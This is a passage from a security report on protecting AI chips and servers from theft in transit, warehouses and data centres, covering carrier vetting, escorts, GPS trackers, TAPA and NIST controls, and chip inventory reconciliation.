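If a carrier has recently changed its owner, phone number, email address or insurance limit, the booking should wait until someone has explained the change. The chips' owner might refuse to use any carrier with such a change in the past six months. That would turn away some honest companies, which is acceptable when the load is worth as much as forty ordinary ones. The carrier's email address should also be checked closely. The FBI's examples of suspicious addresses include free accounts with a company's name before the @ sign, and web domains with one altered letter or an extra hyphen. Thieves also tend to use short-lived internet phone numbers.

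### Release at the dock

In a fictitious pickup, a thief poses as a legitimate carrier and collects the load. The thief doesn't have to break a lock, and the warehouse's own staff may load the truck.

The FBI recommends that companies confirm every pickup through a second channel before releasing the goods, and that they record the people and vehicles involved. Its list covers photographs of the driver, licence, vehicle and number plate, along with the cab and truck numbers, the carrier's federal numbers and everyone's contact details. For AI hardware, a sensible routine would be:

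1. The day before, the carrier gives the driver's name, licence number and number plate to a person at the shipper who has called it on a known number.
2. The shipper gives the carrier a one-time pickup code in that call. Nobody puts the code in an email.
3. At the gate, staff compare the driver, plate and code with the shipper's list before the truck reaches the dock.
4. They ask the driver where the load is going, and compare the answer and the driver's paperwork with their own copy of the bill of lading.
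5. They photograph the loaded pallets and closed doors, record the number of the door seal, and change the custodian in the inventory record for every part in the load.

This routine may add 20 or 30 minutes per truck. The delay when something doesn't match is a harder problem, because a dock supervisor with four trucks waiting will want to accept a plausible excuse. The rule should specify who can approve an exception, and that should not be the person who has to clear the queue.

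Inspecting the driver's licence is the weakest of these checks. If thieves have hired an unsuspecting driver, the licence and truck are genuine, but the driver is working for the wrong company. Checking names against a list that the real carrier gave by phone can catch this, and asking about the destination can reveal an altered bill of lading. A last-minute substitution of driver or truck is the most serious warning sign. A breakdown may explain it, but staff should restart the whole procedure if the number plate has changed.

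In Oakland, a food company's truck arriving to collect computer hardware might have given staff a reason to call. The mismatch would not have proved anything, since the same carrier may haul both groceries and electronics. If the shipper had booked that company and expected that truck, it would have passed the dock check.

### Escorts on the road

Some owners pay for a security car to follow the truck. In 2026, thieves attacked the cars.

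The WIRED investigation covered attacks on two trucks travelling from Silicon Valley to Southern California, each with a private escort. In one attack, someone crashed into the back of the security car and drove off. In the other, the attacker rammed the security car so that it spun out, as police do to end car chases. Both trucks kept going and disappeared. Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who consults on cargo crime, described the attacks but withheld details that would have let WIRED identify the cases, according to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026). WIRED could not confirm the attacks with any of five law enforcement agencies. But Danny Ramon of the freight-monitoring firm Overhaul had heard about the rear-ending from police sources, and an escort company had told J.J. Coughlin of the Southwest Transportation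 Security Council about an attack. All three men suspect the truck drivers were involved.

NBC's October report, "Grand theft AI", also quotes Pachuca and describes two attacks. As Wilkins recounts them, an unmarked police car was escorting one load to a data-centre campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, when another driver rammed the car. The trailer turned up in a lot a few days later without its pallets, which held $13 million of equipment. In the other case, someone rammed the escort of a truck bound for Texas and manipulated its GPS tracker. Wilkins describes the missing cargo as a $10 million server rack. That is about four times what a 72-chip rack cost in earlier deals, so the load may have included more than one rack or much newer hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* places a $13 million theft, presumably that of the Georgia load, around the Mojave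 Desert in June.

The two investigations may describe the same two attacks or four different ones. Southern California and the Mojave both lie on plausible routes from Silicon Valley to Texas and Georgia, so the accounts could overlap. But the trucks WIRED described had private escorts and have not been found, while the Georgia load had a police escort and its trailer was recovered.

In either case the escort was a single point of failure. A security car can deter strangers from stopping a truck, but if the driver is in on the theft, the thieves only have to get rid of the car for a few minutes. The escort's crew should therefore treat any collision as a theft in progress. They or the control room monitoring the trip should call the police immediately and give them the truck's number plate and last known position. A truck that drives on after its escort crashes, with no call from the driver,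 is an obvious warning sign.

A second escort car can stay with the truck while the first deals with a crash. Each car probably costs several thousand dollars for a trip from Oakland to Fort Worth, including crew and overnight stops. A second driver in the truck can reduce the number of stops, but adds wages and doesn't protect the chips if both drivers are dishonest.

### Why one GPS tracker is weak evidence

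A GPS tracker calculates its position from satellite signals and usually reports it over the mobile phone network. The satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out and leave the tracker without a position. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals that make the tracker calculate and report a false position. Someone could also tamper with the tracker or with the online account that displays its reports. In describing the Texas load, Wilkins does not specify which method the thieves used.

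Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which has developed a spoofing detector, says international criminal networks have used spoofing to steal loaded long-haul trucks, and cites the hijacking of tequila shipments as an example. RF Design's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Targets Trucking* reports that the National Motor Freight Traffic Association calls spoofing "a prevalent technique" in the coordinated thefts of 2025. Thieves used it to hide changes of route. Jammers are easy to buy online, where sellers market them as "personal privacy protection devices".

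Even an accurate tracker may not help recover stolen chips if it is attached to the trailer instead of the cargo. In the Georgia case, the trailer was found without its cargo. The same thing happened in Reno, Nevada, in July 2025, when a truck shipment managed by Ceva Logistics vanished with about $15 million of semiconductors and Apple products. Authorities found the empty trailer two weeks later in California, about 280 miles away, according to Rogelberg. A tracker on either trailer would have led police to an empty trailer. In 2026, another $38 million of equipment disappeared in a single incident in Reno. Tom's Hardware does not explain how the thieves took it, so it is impossible to tell which control failed.

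Other signals help only if they don't fail at the same moment as GPS.

| Signal | What it adds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular position | A location worked out from nearby phone masts, without satellites | It may be off by kilometres in open country, and some jammers block phone signals too |
| Door sensor | An alert when someone opens the trailer | Thieves may enter another way, and every legitimate stop at a dock also sets it off |
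| Light sensor in a crate | An alert when someone opens the crate, even after a change of truck | It may miss a crate opened in the dark |
| Tracker inside the goods | The location of the pallet, not the trailer | Metal weakens its signal, its battery runs down, and thieves search for it |
| Scheduled driver contact | An explanation for a stop or detour | A dishonest driver will lie, and an honest one may miss a call |

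Suppose the GPS tracker shows a truck near Phoenix, on course for Texas, while its phone signal is reaching a mast outside San Bernardino. Cellular positions are imprecise, but not by the 300 miles between those places, so one of the two reports must be false. The control room should call the driver and the police without waiting to find out which.

Sensors in the same case share a battery and a phone connection, so a thief who finds the case or jams its connection stops all of them from reporting. An expensive load should instead have one tracker on the trailer and at least one in the goods, with different mobile networks and separate online accounts. The driver should know only about the one on the trailer. Disposable trackers cost tens of dollars and reusable ones perhaps a few hundred plus a subscription, which is far less than the price of a server. The main expense is staffing a control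 room at night.

Losing a truck's signal should also set off an alarm. But trucks lose phone coverage in deserts and mountains every day, so the control room needs a map of the known coverage gaps on each route and a time limit for each gap. If a truck normally reappears after 20 minutes, a call at 30 is reasonable. If the limits are too tight, staff will get false alarms on every trip and start to ignore them.

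Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), a reprint of an August 2025 Reuters report, describes how US authorities secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they considered likely to be diverted to China. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Officials sometimes install trackers with only administrative approval and sometimes under a judge's warrant, which makes the results easier to use in a criminal case. The company that ships the goods may have agreed to the tracker or may know nothing about it.

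Reuters could not establish how often authorities put trackers in chip shipments. They do so only for shipments under investigation, so an owner cannot count on a government tracker to find a stolen load.

Smugglers have largely come to expect trackers. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly check servers for them. An affidavit in a US criminal complaint quotes an alleged co-conspirator telling one of the defendants to look carefully for one. Thieves will probably check too, which is a good reason to put trackers at more than one depth in the load. A tracker in the goods is most useful in the first hours after a theft, before anyone has had time to unpack them.

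Receiving staff may also find a tracker that their company did not install. It could belong to the manufacturer, an insurer, the government or a thief following the load. Staff should photograph it and call the security manager before removing it. The manager will need a list of the company's own devices to confirm that the tracker is not one of them.

### Overnight storage

In September 2026, thieves stole two trailers from the Fremont, California, warehouse of PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks. One trailer had Nvidia branding because PlusAI uses Nvidia chips in its vehicles. Both trailers held about 20,000 pounds of sand each, which the company uses to imitate the weight of freight in tests. The thieves broke open the trailers, found nothing of value and abandoned them.

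Workers noticed the theft the next morning. Police recovered the trailers later that day because a friend of PlusAI's vice-president of legal happened to see them outside an office in Newark and sent a photograph, Rogelberg reports. It was the first theft of a truck or trailer since the company's founding in 2016. The thieves evidently believed the trailers held Nvidia hardware, according to the police account in ABC News. The logo may have given them that idea.

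Plain trailers and cartons cost nothing extra. A lock on the kingpin, the steel pin by which a tractor pulls a trailer, costs perhaps a hundred dollars and stops thieves from quickly hitching up the trailer. Thieves with tools and time can remove the lock, so the yard also needs a guard or a camera that someone watches live. A camera that only records would have shown PlusAI what happened without stopping the theft.

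The best protection is never to leave a loaded trailer parked. The shipper can schedule pickups so that trucks arrive during the receiver's working hours, and can rule out Friday afternoon pickups for Monday delivery. If the truck must stop, the owner should choose the site in advance. According to the certification company DQS, TAPA's regional body for Europe, the Middle East and Africa has a separate parking standard that covers access control, lighting and monitoring. Guarded sites charge more, and there may be none at the right point on the route.

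Warehouses should keep chips in a locked high-value cage with its own access list, but they do not always have one. TAPA's *Facility Security Requirements* (2023) allows an operator to apply for a waiver if it signs a declaration that none of its customers requires a cage. A chip owner should therefore require a cage in the contract and ask to see any waivers before sending chips.

Insiders are difficult to guard against. David Warrick of Overhaul told Rogelberg that criminal groups have penetrated the supply chain "at all levels", including drivers and warehouse operators. The theft of Nvidia chips within a day of their scheduled delivery in December 2024 could be a sign that an insider leaked the schedule, though thieves watching the building might also have been lucky. Owners can limit what insiders can leak by giving the warehouse only a reference number and the handling requirements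 until the day of the pickup. But staff who don't know what is in a crate may leave it outside the cage, so at least one supervisor has to know. Warning signs include an employee who looks up shipments outside their own work and a car that keeps returning to the street outside.

### Delivery and receipt

An overdue truck is a warning sign that is easy to detect if someone at the destination knows when to expect it. When the truck leaves, the shipper should send the receiver the arrival time, seal number and list of serial numbers without going through the carrier. If the truck is late, the receiver calls the shipper, and the shipper calls the driver and the carrier on phone numbers it already had. An email about a breakdown is not enough, because thieves who control the carrier's account can send one. In the Oakland case, a rule that required reporting any load six hours overdue to the police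 would probably have saved more than a week.

Such a rule will cause some false alarms, such as calls about trucks stuck in traffic. Police may also be reluctant to open a case so early. The shipper can reduce both problems by agreeing with the carrier in advance that a missed check-in counts as a suspected theft, and by keeping the photographs and vehicle details from the dock ready to send.

The shipper should treat a change of delivery address during the trip like a change of driver at pickup. Only one named person at the shipper should be able to approve the change, and that person should tell the driver directly. Dock staff can give every driver a card with that person's number, so that an honest driver hired by thieves can check a new address.

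When the truck arrives, staff compare the seal number with the one recorded at departure, photograph the seal and cut it themselves. They count and weigh the pallets, look for new shrink-wrap or tape, and scan the serials against the supplier's list before signing the delivery receipt. This can take an hour or more, and carriers often charge for waiting time, so a receiver in a hurry may sign first and scan the following week. When there is no time to scan everything, staff should at least weigh each pallet, note on the receipt that they have not checked the contents, and keep the goods locked in the cage until they have scanned everything.

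### What TAPA certification covers

An owner who uses an outside carrier or warehouse usually cannot inspect all these controls in person. The best-known substitute is certification to TAPA's standards, each of which has three levels. The standards are voluntary, but a shipper can require them by contract.

| Standard | Level | Protection | Who can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | A | Elevated | Independent audit body |
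| Facility | B | Moderate | Independent audit body |
| Facility | C | Standard | Independent audit body, or a trained auditor inside the company |
| Trucking | 1 | Elevated | Independent audit body |
| Trucking | 2 | Moderate | Independent audit body |
| Trucking | 3 | Basic | Independent audit body, or a trained auditor inside the company |

The facility levels come from BSI's *Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA) Certification*, and the trucking levels from TAPA's *Trucking Security Requirements* (2023). Hard-sided trailers, vans and sea containers can qualify for any trucking level, but a curtain-sided trailer, which a thief can open with a knife, qualifies only for Level 3. FleetOwner's *Truck security standards set for high-value freight* describes an older edition of the trucking requirements, which required two-way communication on trucks at all three levels but detailed,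 documented trailer tracking only at Level 1.

Many of the protections that would help against the thefts of 2026 are optional in the 2023 trucking standard. These include monitoring with tracking, alarms and a response, stronger locks, escorts, alarms in the walls of the cargo compartment, and protection against cyberattacks. They become mandatory only if the carrier or its customer selects them for the audit, and a self-certified carrier cannot include them. Asking for a Level 1 carrier therefore does not guarantee an escort. The 2023 facility standard addresses fraud more directly by listing fictitious pickups among the events that a site's yearly risk assessment must cover.

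The vehicle checks also have a weakness, because carriers help choose which trucks are inspected. Under the 2023 rules, an auditor of a fleet with more than 300 registered vehicles inspects 7 percent of them, up to a maximum of 25. The auditor first lists three times as many vehicles as will be inspected, and the carrier chooses which of those to present. For a fleet of 1,000, the carrier picks 25 trucks from a list of 75. If 50 of those 75 fell short of the standard, the carrier could still present the 25 that met it. This choice keeps carriers from having to take too many trucks off the road, but it also means the certificate doesn't show that the whole fleet meets the standard. Dock staff can at least ask for the carrier's vehicle register and check that the arriving truck is on it.

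TAPA revised both standards in 2026. The new editions took effect on 15 September in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to *TAPA EMEA updates supply chain security standards* (Kühl, 2026). The trucking standard now puts its auditing and sampling rules in a separate document, so owners should check whether the carrier still picks which of its trucks are audited. According to DQS's summary, the new facility standard requires sites to prioritise camera coverage of loading, storage and transfer areas, and has more detailed rules for visitors, subcontractors, walls and roof access. Cybersecurity remains optional, and sites may accept digital identity documents from drivers where local law allows.

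Under DQS's timetable, which follows TAPA's Asia-Pacific branch, auditors can issue certificates to the 2023 standards until 31 December 2026. These certificates stay valid for three years, so a buyer in 2029 may receive a valid certificate to rules from 2023. The contract should name the edition, the level and any optional extras. For a warehouse, it should also name the exact site, because a facility certificate does not cover the operator's other buildings.

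TAPA does not guarantee that fully applying its standards will prevent theft, and it leaves liability to the contract between customer and carrier. Certification also does little to prevent impersonation, and if thieves use a certified carrier's name, the certificate makes them more convincing.

### When a control pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how much protection a load can justify. The figures here are illustrative, apart from the value of the Oakland shipment. A measure that costs $10,000 on a load worth $11.4 million pays for itself if it reduces the chance of total loss by more than

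$10,000 ÷ $11,400,000 ≈ 0.00088, or about 1 in 1,140.

For a load worth $273,990, the average value of a theft in 2025, the same measure would have to reduce the chance of theft by about 1 in 27. That is why ordinary freight travels without escorts, and why a carrier's usual procedures are a poor guide to protecting AI hardware.

The result depends on the initial risk of theft. If that risk is 1 in 500, the measure must remove about 44 percent of it to pay for itself. If it is 1 in 2,000, even a perfect measure would cost more than it saved. Each additional measure also has less risk left to remove. Suppose the initial risk is 1 in 200, which makes the expected loss $57,000, and each $10,000 measure halves the remaining risk. The first measure saves $28,500 and the second $14,250, but the third saves only about $7,100 and isn't worth buying.

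Nobody has published the risk of theft for a truckload of AI servers. Wilkins reports that NBC identified about two dozen thefts of data-centre components in the United States since the start of 2025, but the number of loads that arrived safely is unknown. If 24,000 did, the average risk would be about 1 in 1,000, and a measure costing $10,000 per load would have to stop nearly every theft to pay for itself. Unreported thefts would make the risk higher. The risk is also surely higher for a load posted on an open board and carried by an unfamiliar carrier than for one with a contracted carrier and a confirmed driver. It therefore makes sense to spend first on cheap controls for every load, such as the call-back, the pickup code and the overdue-truck rule. Escorts make most sense for the largest loads and the riskiest routes.

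Delay and insurance can change the answer for a particular company. Verisk told Rogelberg that disruption can cost several times the value of the stolen technology. If the full cost of the Oakland loss were twice its invoice value, the break-even point would fall to 1 in 2,280. Insurance raises the break-even point. An owner who would bear only the first $250,000 of a loss gains from the $10,000 measure only if it cuts the risk by at least 1 in 25. An insurer that wants escorts or hidden trackers will therefore usually have to require them in the policy or offer a lower premium.

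## Protecting chips inside the data centre

Once staff have scanned a server at the receiving dock, the people best placed to steal it are employees, contractors and guards who have a badge and a reason to be near it. Fences and gates do little to stop them. Operators design data centres mainly to protect customers' data and keep machines running, so their controls are often better at detecting a stolen hard drive than a stolen GPU.

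### From the fence to the server

| Layer | What it detects or delays | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fence, gates and patrols | Strangers on foot, unexpected vehicles | Anyone on the day's access list |
| Vetting and time-limited access | False identities, people whose work there has ended | An employee who turns dishonest later |
| Single-person door | Someone who follows a badge holder in | A badge holder acting alone |
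| Locked hall or cage | Staff from other areas, other tenants | Technicians who work inside it |
| Locked rack | Anyone without the key, for some minutes | Someone who has signed out the key |
| Chassis-opening sensor | An opened server, if somebody reads the alert | Boxed servers, openings during approved repairs |
| Camera | Who was there, and when | Anything nobody looks at before the footage expires |
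| Search on the way out | Metal under clothing or in a bag | Goods that leave through the dock |

The largest operators publish some details of their sites. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) describes Google's circle lock, a tube-shaped door that admits one person at a time, checks their badge and scans their eyes. According to *Data Center Controls*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires people to badge both in and out of server rooms, and an alarm sounds if someone leaves without badging out. Comparing entry and exit times shows how long each person stayed, which is useful if a module disappears on a day when six people entered the room.

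Microsoft screens everyone entering or leaving the data-centre floor with full-body metal detection. This should catch someone carrying a GPU module, which is largely metal and weighs more than a kilogram with its heat sink. A complete eight-chip server weighs over 100 kilograms and has to leave on a trolley through a goods door. Metal detection doesn't help there because legitimate loads also contain metal.

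Microsoft also has cameras on the front and back of every rack, and keeps footage for at least 90 days unless local law differs. That may be slightly too short for an owner who counts spares once a quarter. If someone steals a module the day after a count, the next count may come 91 days later, after the footage has been deleted. Footage should be kept at least a few weeks longer than the gap between counts. Someone also has to review it. NIST's optional video control calls for recording, periodic review and retention, but not live monitoring.

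The published rules focus more on data than on processors. AWS requires staff to destroy or wipe storage media before it leaves a data centre, but this rule would not stop someone from removing a GPU. Wong describes how Google tracks hard drives from purchase to destruction, though according to a Google white paper, the company uses bar codes to track all equipment. AWS keeps a central inventory of its assets that records their owner, location, status and maintenance. None of these sources gives a loss rate or the result of an inventory count.

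### Why a running chip is harder to take

If a technician pulls a module out of a working server, the program using it crashes, and in a large training job one lost chip can interrupt work on thousands of others. The driver reports a missing GPU, and the server's management controller may log a loss of power and an opened lid. The technician also has to slide out a very heavy machine, disconnect the power and perhaps the coolant hoses, and unfasten the module, probably in front of a camera. Taking a boxed module from a storeroom triggers none of these alerts, and the inventory still lists the module until someone checks the shelf.

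Google combines such signals, so an alarm from a locked rack's door together with a chassis-opening signal might count as a high-risk event. Its systems can then wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move the work to other machines. These steps protect the data but don't stop someone from carrying the chip out of the building. An owner worried about hardware theft should have the same alert send a guard to the rack and stop goods from leaving until the guard has checked the rack.

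Chips fail often enough that staff will usually assume a GPU that stops responding is broken. If the technician who removed the module can also close the repair ticket, they could steal the module and explain the alarm as a hardware failure. The ticket should stay open until someone else has scanned the failed module.

### Docks, staging rooms and storerooms

At Google, according to Wong, trucks need approval before they enter the loading dock, the dock is physically separate from the rest of the data centre, and a guard must be present for every shipment. The risk of theft is greatest before anyone has entered the goods in the inventory, because the person who ordered them may have the only record of what should be there. The IRS's *Information technology professional pleads guilty to selling stolen MacBooks* (2024) describes a senior IT director who ordered laptops for his company's employees,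 stole some of them and sold them for cash. Whoever buys AI chips should not also receive them or record their arrival. The finance department can then compare the supplier's invoice with the dock's scans before paying.

New servers can be stolen from the staging room, where technicians unpack and test them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Department Contractor Pleads Guilty to Stealing Computers* describes a contractor who configured computers before the State Department issued them to staff, and who admitted stealing up to 16. He had a security clearance, so vetting had not prevented the theft. The simplest protection is to leave nothing in the staging room overnight. If servers must stay there, two people can count the crates at the end of each shift, which takes a few minutes.

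Spares may sit on a shelf for months. The Fairfax County Police Department's *County IT Employee Arrested for Embezzlement* (2022) reports that county employees in Virginia found 178 Wi-Fi units missing in 2022. A company in Massachusetts had 112 of them. Police alleged that a county IT employee had posed as an independent technician and sold units to a dealer, who passed them on, and that he had hidden another 48 at a county fire station. A thief may move equipment to a less secure building on the owner's property first, so a search should cover those buildings too.

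Fewer people should have access to the spares cage than to the hall around it. It also helps if staff release a spare only against a repair ticket and return the failed module to the cage by the end of the shift. Access should end on the day someone leaves the job. Bernama's *PENANG COPS NAB MAN SUSPECTED OF STEALING RM120,000 IN ELECTRONIC CHIPS* (2025) reports that Malaysian police arrested a former warehouse worker suspected of taking eight chip components worth RM120,000, or about $28,000. These were not AI chips, and together they were worth less than one AI accelerator. The company had identified him through an internal audit and camera footage.

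### Repair benches and retired equipment

Theft is hard to notice at a repair bench, where opened servers and loose parts are normal. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* describes a supervisor accused of taking processors, memory and drives from government computers and replacing them with inferior parts, with damage estimated at $105,800. Counting the computers would not have revealed such swaps, because every computer was still there. After each repair, someone other than the repairer should start the server and check every module's model, serial number and memory size against the inventory.

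Staff may also stop watching equipment that the company has written off. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guilty Plea in Theft and Sale of Hundreds of Government-Issued Phones* (2025) concerns phones, laptops and other devices that the government had marked for destruction. A retired GPU may still be worth thousands of dollars, so it should stay in a locked cage and remain on the inventory until it leaves the site.

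### Half-built sites

On 31 July 2026, burglars entered a data-centre construction site in Sterling, Virginia. Sheriff's deputies later stopped a rental truck and arrested three men, according to Fox 5 DC's *3 arrested, 2 wanted for $100k copper heist*. Oladimeji (2026) reports in *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire* that the truck held about $100,000 worth of copper wire. Three AI chips, which would fit in a rucksack, are worth almost as much as the copper.

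A building site has temporary fences, doors without locks, cameras without power and workers from dozens of subcontractors. Chips may arrive before the site is secure because the server builder and the electrician work to separate schedules. The owner should refuse delivery until the data hall has permanent walls and doors, working badge readers and cameras, and a current list of everyone allowed in. The security manager should decide when the hall is ready, because the construction manager is under pressure to finish on time.

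If servers arrive too early, it is usually best to store them in a secure warehouse, or otherwise in a temporary cage with a guard. At $40 an hour, staffing one guard post around the clock costs about $29,000 a month, roughly the price of a single chip. Contractors' badges should expire every week unless their employer renews them, and the owner should change every lock when the builders leave.

### Taking a chip out lawfully

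A chip may leave a data centre for repair, resale, scrap or a move to another site. Every removal should meet four conditions:

- Someone who will not handle the chip has authorised its removal in writing, by serial number.
- Two people stay with the chip from its rack or shelf to the door.
- A guard scans the chip itself at the door and finds a matching authorisation.
- The inventory shows the new custodian and location before the vehicle leaves.

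Control MA-2 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires explicit approval, from an approver the organisation chooses, before equipment leaves for off-site repair. NIST suggests recording who did the work, who escorted them, and which parts they removed or replaced.

For Northfield AI, Harbour Colocation's tenant, the repair of 19 November would go like this:

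1. Northfield's monitoring software reports a fault in module GM-7105 and opens a repair ticket. A Harbour technician tests the module and confirms the fault.
2. Northfield's asset manager, who works in another city, authorises the removal of GM-7105 to a named repair firm, valid for that day only.
3. The technician and a second Harbour employee fetch the spare, GM-7260, and fit it. They carry the failed module to the goods door in an open carton.
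4. The guard scans the serial number on the module, checks it against the authorisation and makes sure that nothing else is in the carton. The guard then closes the carton with a numbered seal.
5. The scan updates the inventory, and the repair firm's courier signs for the carton.
6. The repair firm scans the module on arrival and sends its serial number directly to the asset manager, who closes the authorisation. If the firm has sent nothing after two days, the asset manager calls it.

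These steps might add half an hour of staff time. The simplest and most important rule is that nothing leaves without paperwork. According to the Fairfax County Police Department's *Three Men Arrested for Embezzling County Computers* (2022), detectives investigating a case involving several thousand surplus school laptops found that a recycling company's truck had come to the warehouse several times, and that the driver would not get out or show the required documents.

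### A removal with a step missing

On 14 January, another of Northfield's modules, GM-7103, fails. This time the technician offers to drive it to the repair firm. The day's combined records follow.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | Monitoring software | GM-7103 has stopped responding |
| 09:40 | Removal authorisation | GM-7103, one module, to repair firm, today only |
| 10:05 | Spares cage badge log | Technician enters, leaves at 10:09 |
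| 10:41 | Inventory | Spare GM-7261 in service in position 3 |
| 10:58 | Spares cage badge log | Technician enters, leaves at 11:01 |
| 11:20 | Goods door | Guard scans carton label: GM-7103 |
| 14:05 | Repair firm's receipt | GM-7103 received |
| 17:30 | Removal form | Second employee signs as witness |

A technician removing a failed module put a working spare, GM-7262, in the same carton and delivered only the failed one. The authorisation, door scan and receipt all show the failed module's serial number, so a reviewer who compares only those three will approve the removal.

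The missing step was a check of the carton's contents at 11:20, when the guard only scanned its label. Opening the carton would have exposed the theft, and so would weighing it, since two modules weigh about twice as much as one. The badge log also shows a second visit to the cage after the replacement was running, and the witness signed six hours after the carton had left. The theft was easier because the technician was also the courier, so nobody else saw the contents between the server and the repair firm.

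GM-7262 is missing, but the inventory will list it on its shelf until somebody checks. If Northfield had required two people's badges to open the cage and a ticket for each spare, the thief would have needed an accomplice for the second visit.

### What NIST asks

NIST's catalogue applies to US federal agencies, and many companies use it voluntarily. It groups controls into baselines for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Many controls, including the inventory control, CM-8, leave blanks for the organisation to fill in.

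| Control | What it requires | Baselines | What a chip owner should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-3, physical access | Check authorisation before entry, control entry and exit, keep logs, escort visitors where required, keep an inventory of keys | Low, moderate, high | The spares cage, staging room and dock as controlled areas |
| PE-16, delivery and removal | Authorise and control chosen types of component as they enter and leave, and keep records of them | Low, moderate, high | Every server, baseboard and GPU module, working or not |
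| PE-20, asset tracking | Use a chosen technology to track chosen assets within chosen areas | None | Module-level tracking, including spares |

The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 PE-3* summarises the physical access control, and Open Security Architecture's *PE-16 Delivery and Removal* gives the baselines for removals. The most important part of PE-16 is the blank where an organisation lists the types of components the control covers. If it lists only "servers", the control doesn't cover a loose GPU carried out by a technician.

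PE-3 has an optional extension that is more relevant to chip theft. It calls for checks at the perimeter for the removal of system components, at a frequency the organisation chooses. Other extensions cover round-the-clock guards and lockable casings. In Open Security Architecture's list, the high baseline includes extra access checks for rooms that contain the system, but no baseline includes the perimeter checks. Its *PE-20 Asset Monitoring and Tracking* shows no baseline for asset tracking either. A site can therefore meet even the high baseline without searching anyone for hardware or tracking where its chips are. NIST's latest update, released in August 2025, left all three controls unchanged.

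### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 show

Few customers can inspect a data centre, so most rely on audit documents. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information-security risks. A certificate means an auditor found a working management system for the sites and services it covers. The organisation chooses controls based on its own risk assessment and lists them in a statement of applicability, which a customer should ask to see.

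Open Security Architecture matches PE-16 to ISO controls on acceptable use, physical entry and storage media. GPUs fit poorly under the storage media control. The 2013 edition of ISO 27001 had a separate control against taking equipment off site without authorisation, but the 2022 edition merged it into the one on storage media. An auditor could therefore test carefully how a site handles old drives without ever asking about accelerators.

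A SOC 2 report is an accountant's examination of a service provider's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. Type 2 is more useful for judging theft controls, but its tests usually rely on samples. Checking the signatures on 25 removal authorisations, for example, would not reveal a chip that was removed without authorisation. To find that, the auditor would have to choose serial numbers from the inventory and ask to see the chips.

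Neither document normally states how many chips are missing. AWS's *Data Layer* mentions external audits against more than 2,600 requirements a year. Auditors may watch camera feeds, observe entrances, examine access devices and ask staff how they dispose of media. These checks are good evidence that the doors and cameras work, but they don't show whether any chips are missing. A customer concerned about theft should also ask how many chips were unaccounted for at the last count, and request a few door scans to trace back to their authorisations.

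### Rented space

When a company owns both the building and the chips, one management team can be responsible for physical access, inventory and staff. In rented space, each party sees only part of what happens.

| Party | What it can see | What it may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | People at the doors, pallets at the dock | The tenant knows what is in its own cage |
| Chip owner | Serial numbers, invoices, signals from running chips | The landlord would notice hardware leaving |
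| Cloud customer | The computing it rents | The provider counts its chips |

The cloud customer is the least able to notice a theft, because if a machine disappears, the provider can move the customer's work to another and the service carries on. The chip owner may not be much more able to notice if it has no staff on site and pays the landlord's technicians to do repairs, as Northfield does.

Audit reports can hide the gap. A landlord's SOC 2 report normally lists controls that the landlord expects tenants to run, and a cloud provider's report may leave out the landlord's controls altogether. Someone who reads only one of these reports could easily think it covers the whole building.

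Google deals with this by adding its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors in third-party data centres, independent of the landlord's. A small tenant cannot afford that, but it can put the main duties in the contract. The contract should specify who counts the modules and how often. It should also forbid the landlord's guards from releasing hardware without the tenant's authorisation, and give the tenant access to footage within a day of a suspected loss.

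One advantage of rented space is that the landlord's door log is independent of the owner's inventory, so an insider would have to falsify both to hide a theft. At an owner-run site, a single administrator may have access to both the badge system and the inventory, so the company has to deliberately separate control of the two.

### Few public records of theft

There seems to be no public police or court record of AI chips stolen from inside a working data centre. The AI-hardware thefts that Fortune (2026) describes took place in transit or in storage. The closest documented cases are thefts of laptops, phones, network equipment and ordinary computer parts.

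Good security partly explains the lack of reported large burglaries at data centres. A gang that took a rack from a running hall would shut down machines, pass several cameras and need a truck at the dock. The police, an insurer and many employees would soon know, and the story would probably reach the press, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that large burglaries are rare.

An employer that catches an insider stealing a few modules can dismiss the person quietly, and no general rule obliges it to announce the loss. A listed company must disclose events that matter to its investors, but the loss of one $31,000 module is too small to matter to investors in a company that spends billions on hardware. Data breach laws are unlikely to apply either, because a GPU does not keep customers' data once the power is off.

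The cases of stolen IT equipment described above also suggest that private companies disclose less. Five of the seven involve equipment belonging to public bodies, although most computers belong to private companies and individuals. Public bodies may have weaker controls, but they are also more likely to call the police and publish the result. The lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence about how often small thefts happen, and an owner that records only whole servers may not know when parts are stolen from them.

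## Counting the chips and explaining the differences

The inventory, dock scans and removal forms record which chips should be in the building. To check these records, the owner has to count the chips and explain every difference.

### The chip balance

The calculation takes two lines:

expected count = opening count + chips received − chips removed

unaccounted difference = expected count − chips found

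Suppose Northfield AI starts a quarter with 10,000 chips in Harbour Colocation's building.

| Entry | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Opening count | | 10,000 |
| Received from the supplier | +512 | 10,512 |
| Sent for repair | −45 | 10,467 |
| Returned from repair | +40 | 10,507 |
| Retired and taken away | −64 | 10,443 |
| Found at the closing count | | 10,427 |
| Unaccounted difference | | 16 |

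Sixteen chips would fill two eight-GPU servers, and at $31,000 each they are worth about half a million dollars.

The opening figure has to come from an earlier physical count. If Northfield had copied it from the ledger, a chip that vanished two years ago would look like a loss from this quarter. Five of the chips sent for repair have not come back, so Northfield owns 10,448 chips but expects only 10,443 in the building. An accountant who compared the count with the ownership figure would report 21 missing, including those five.

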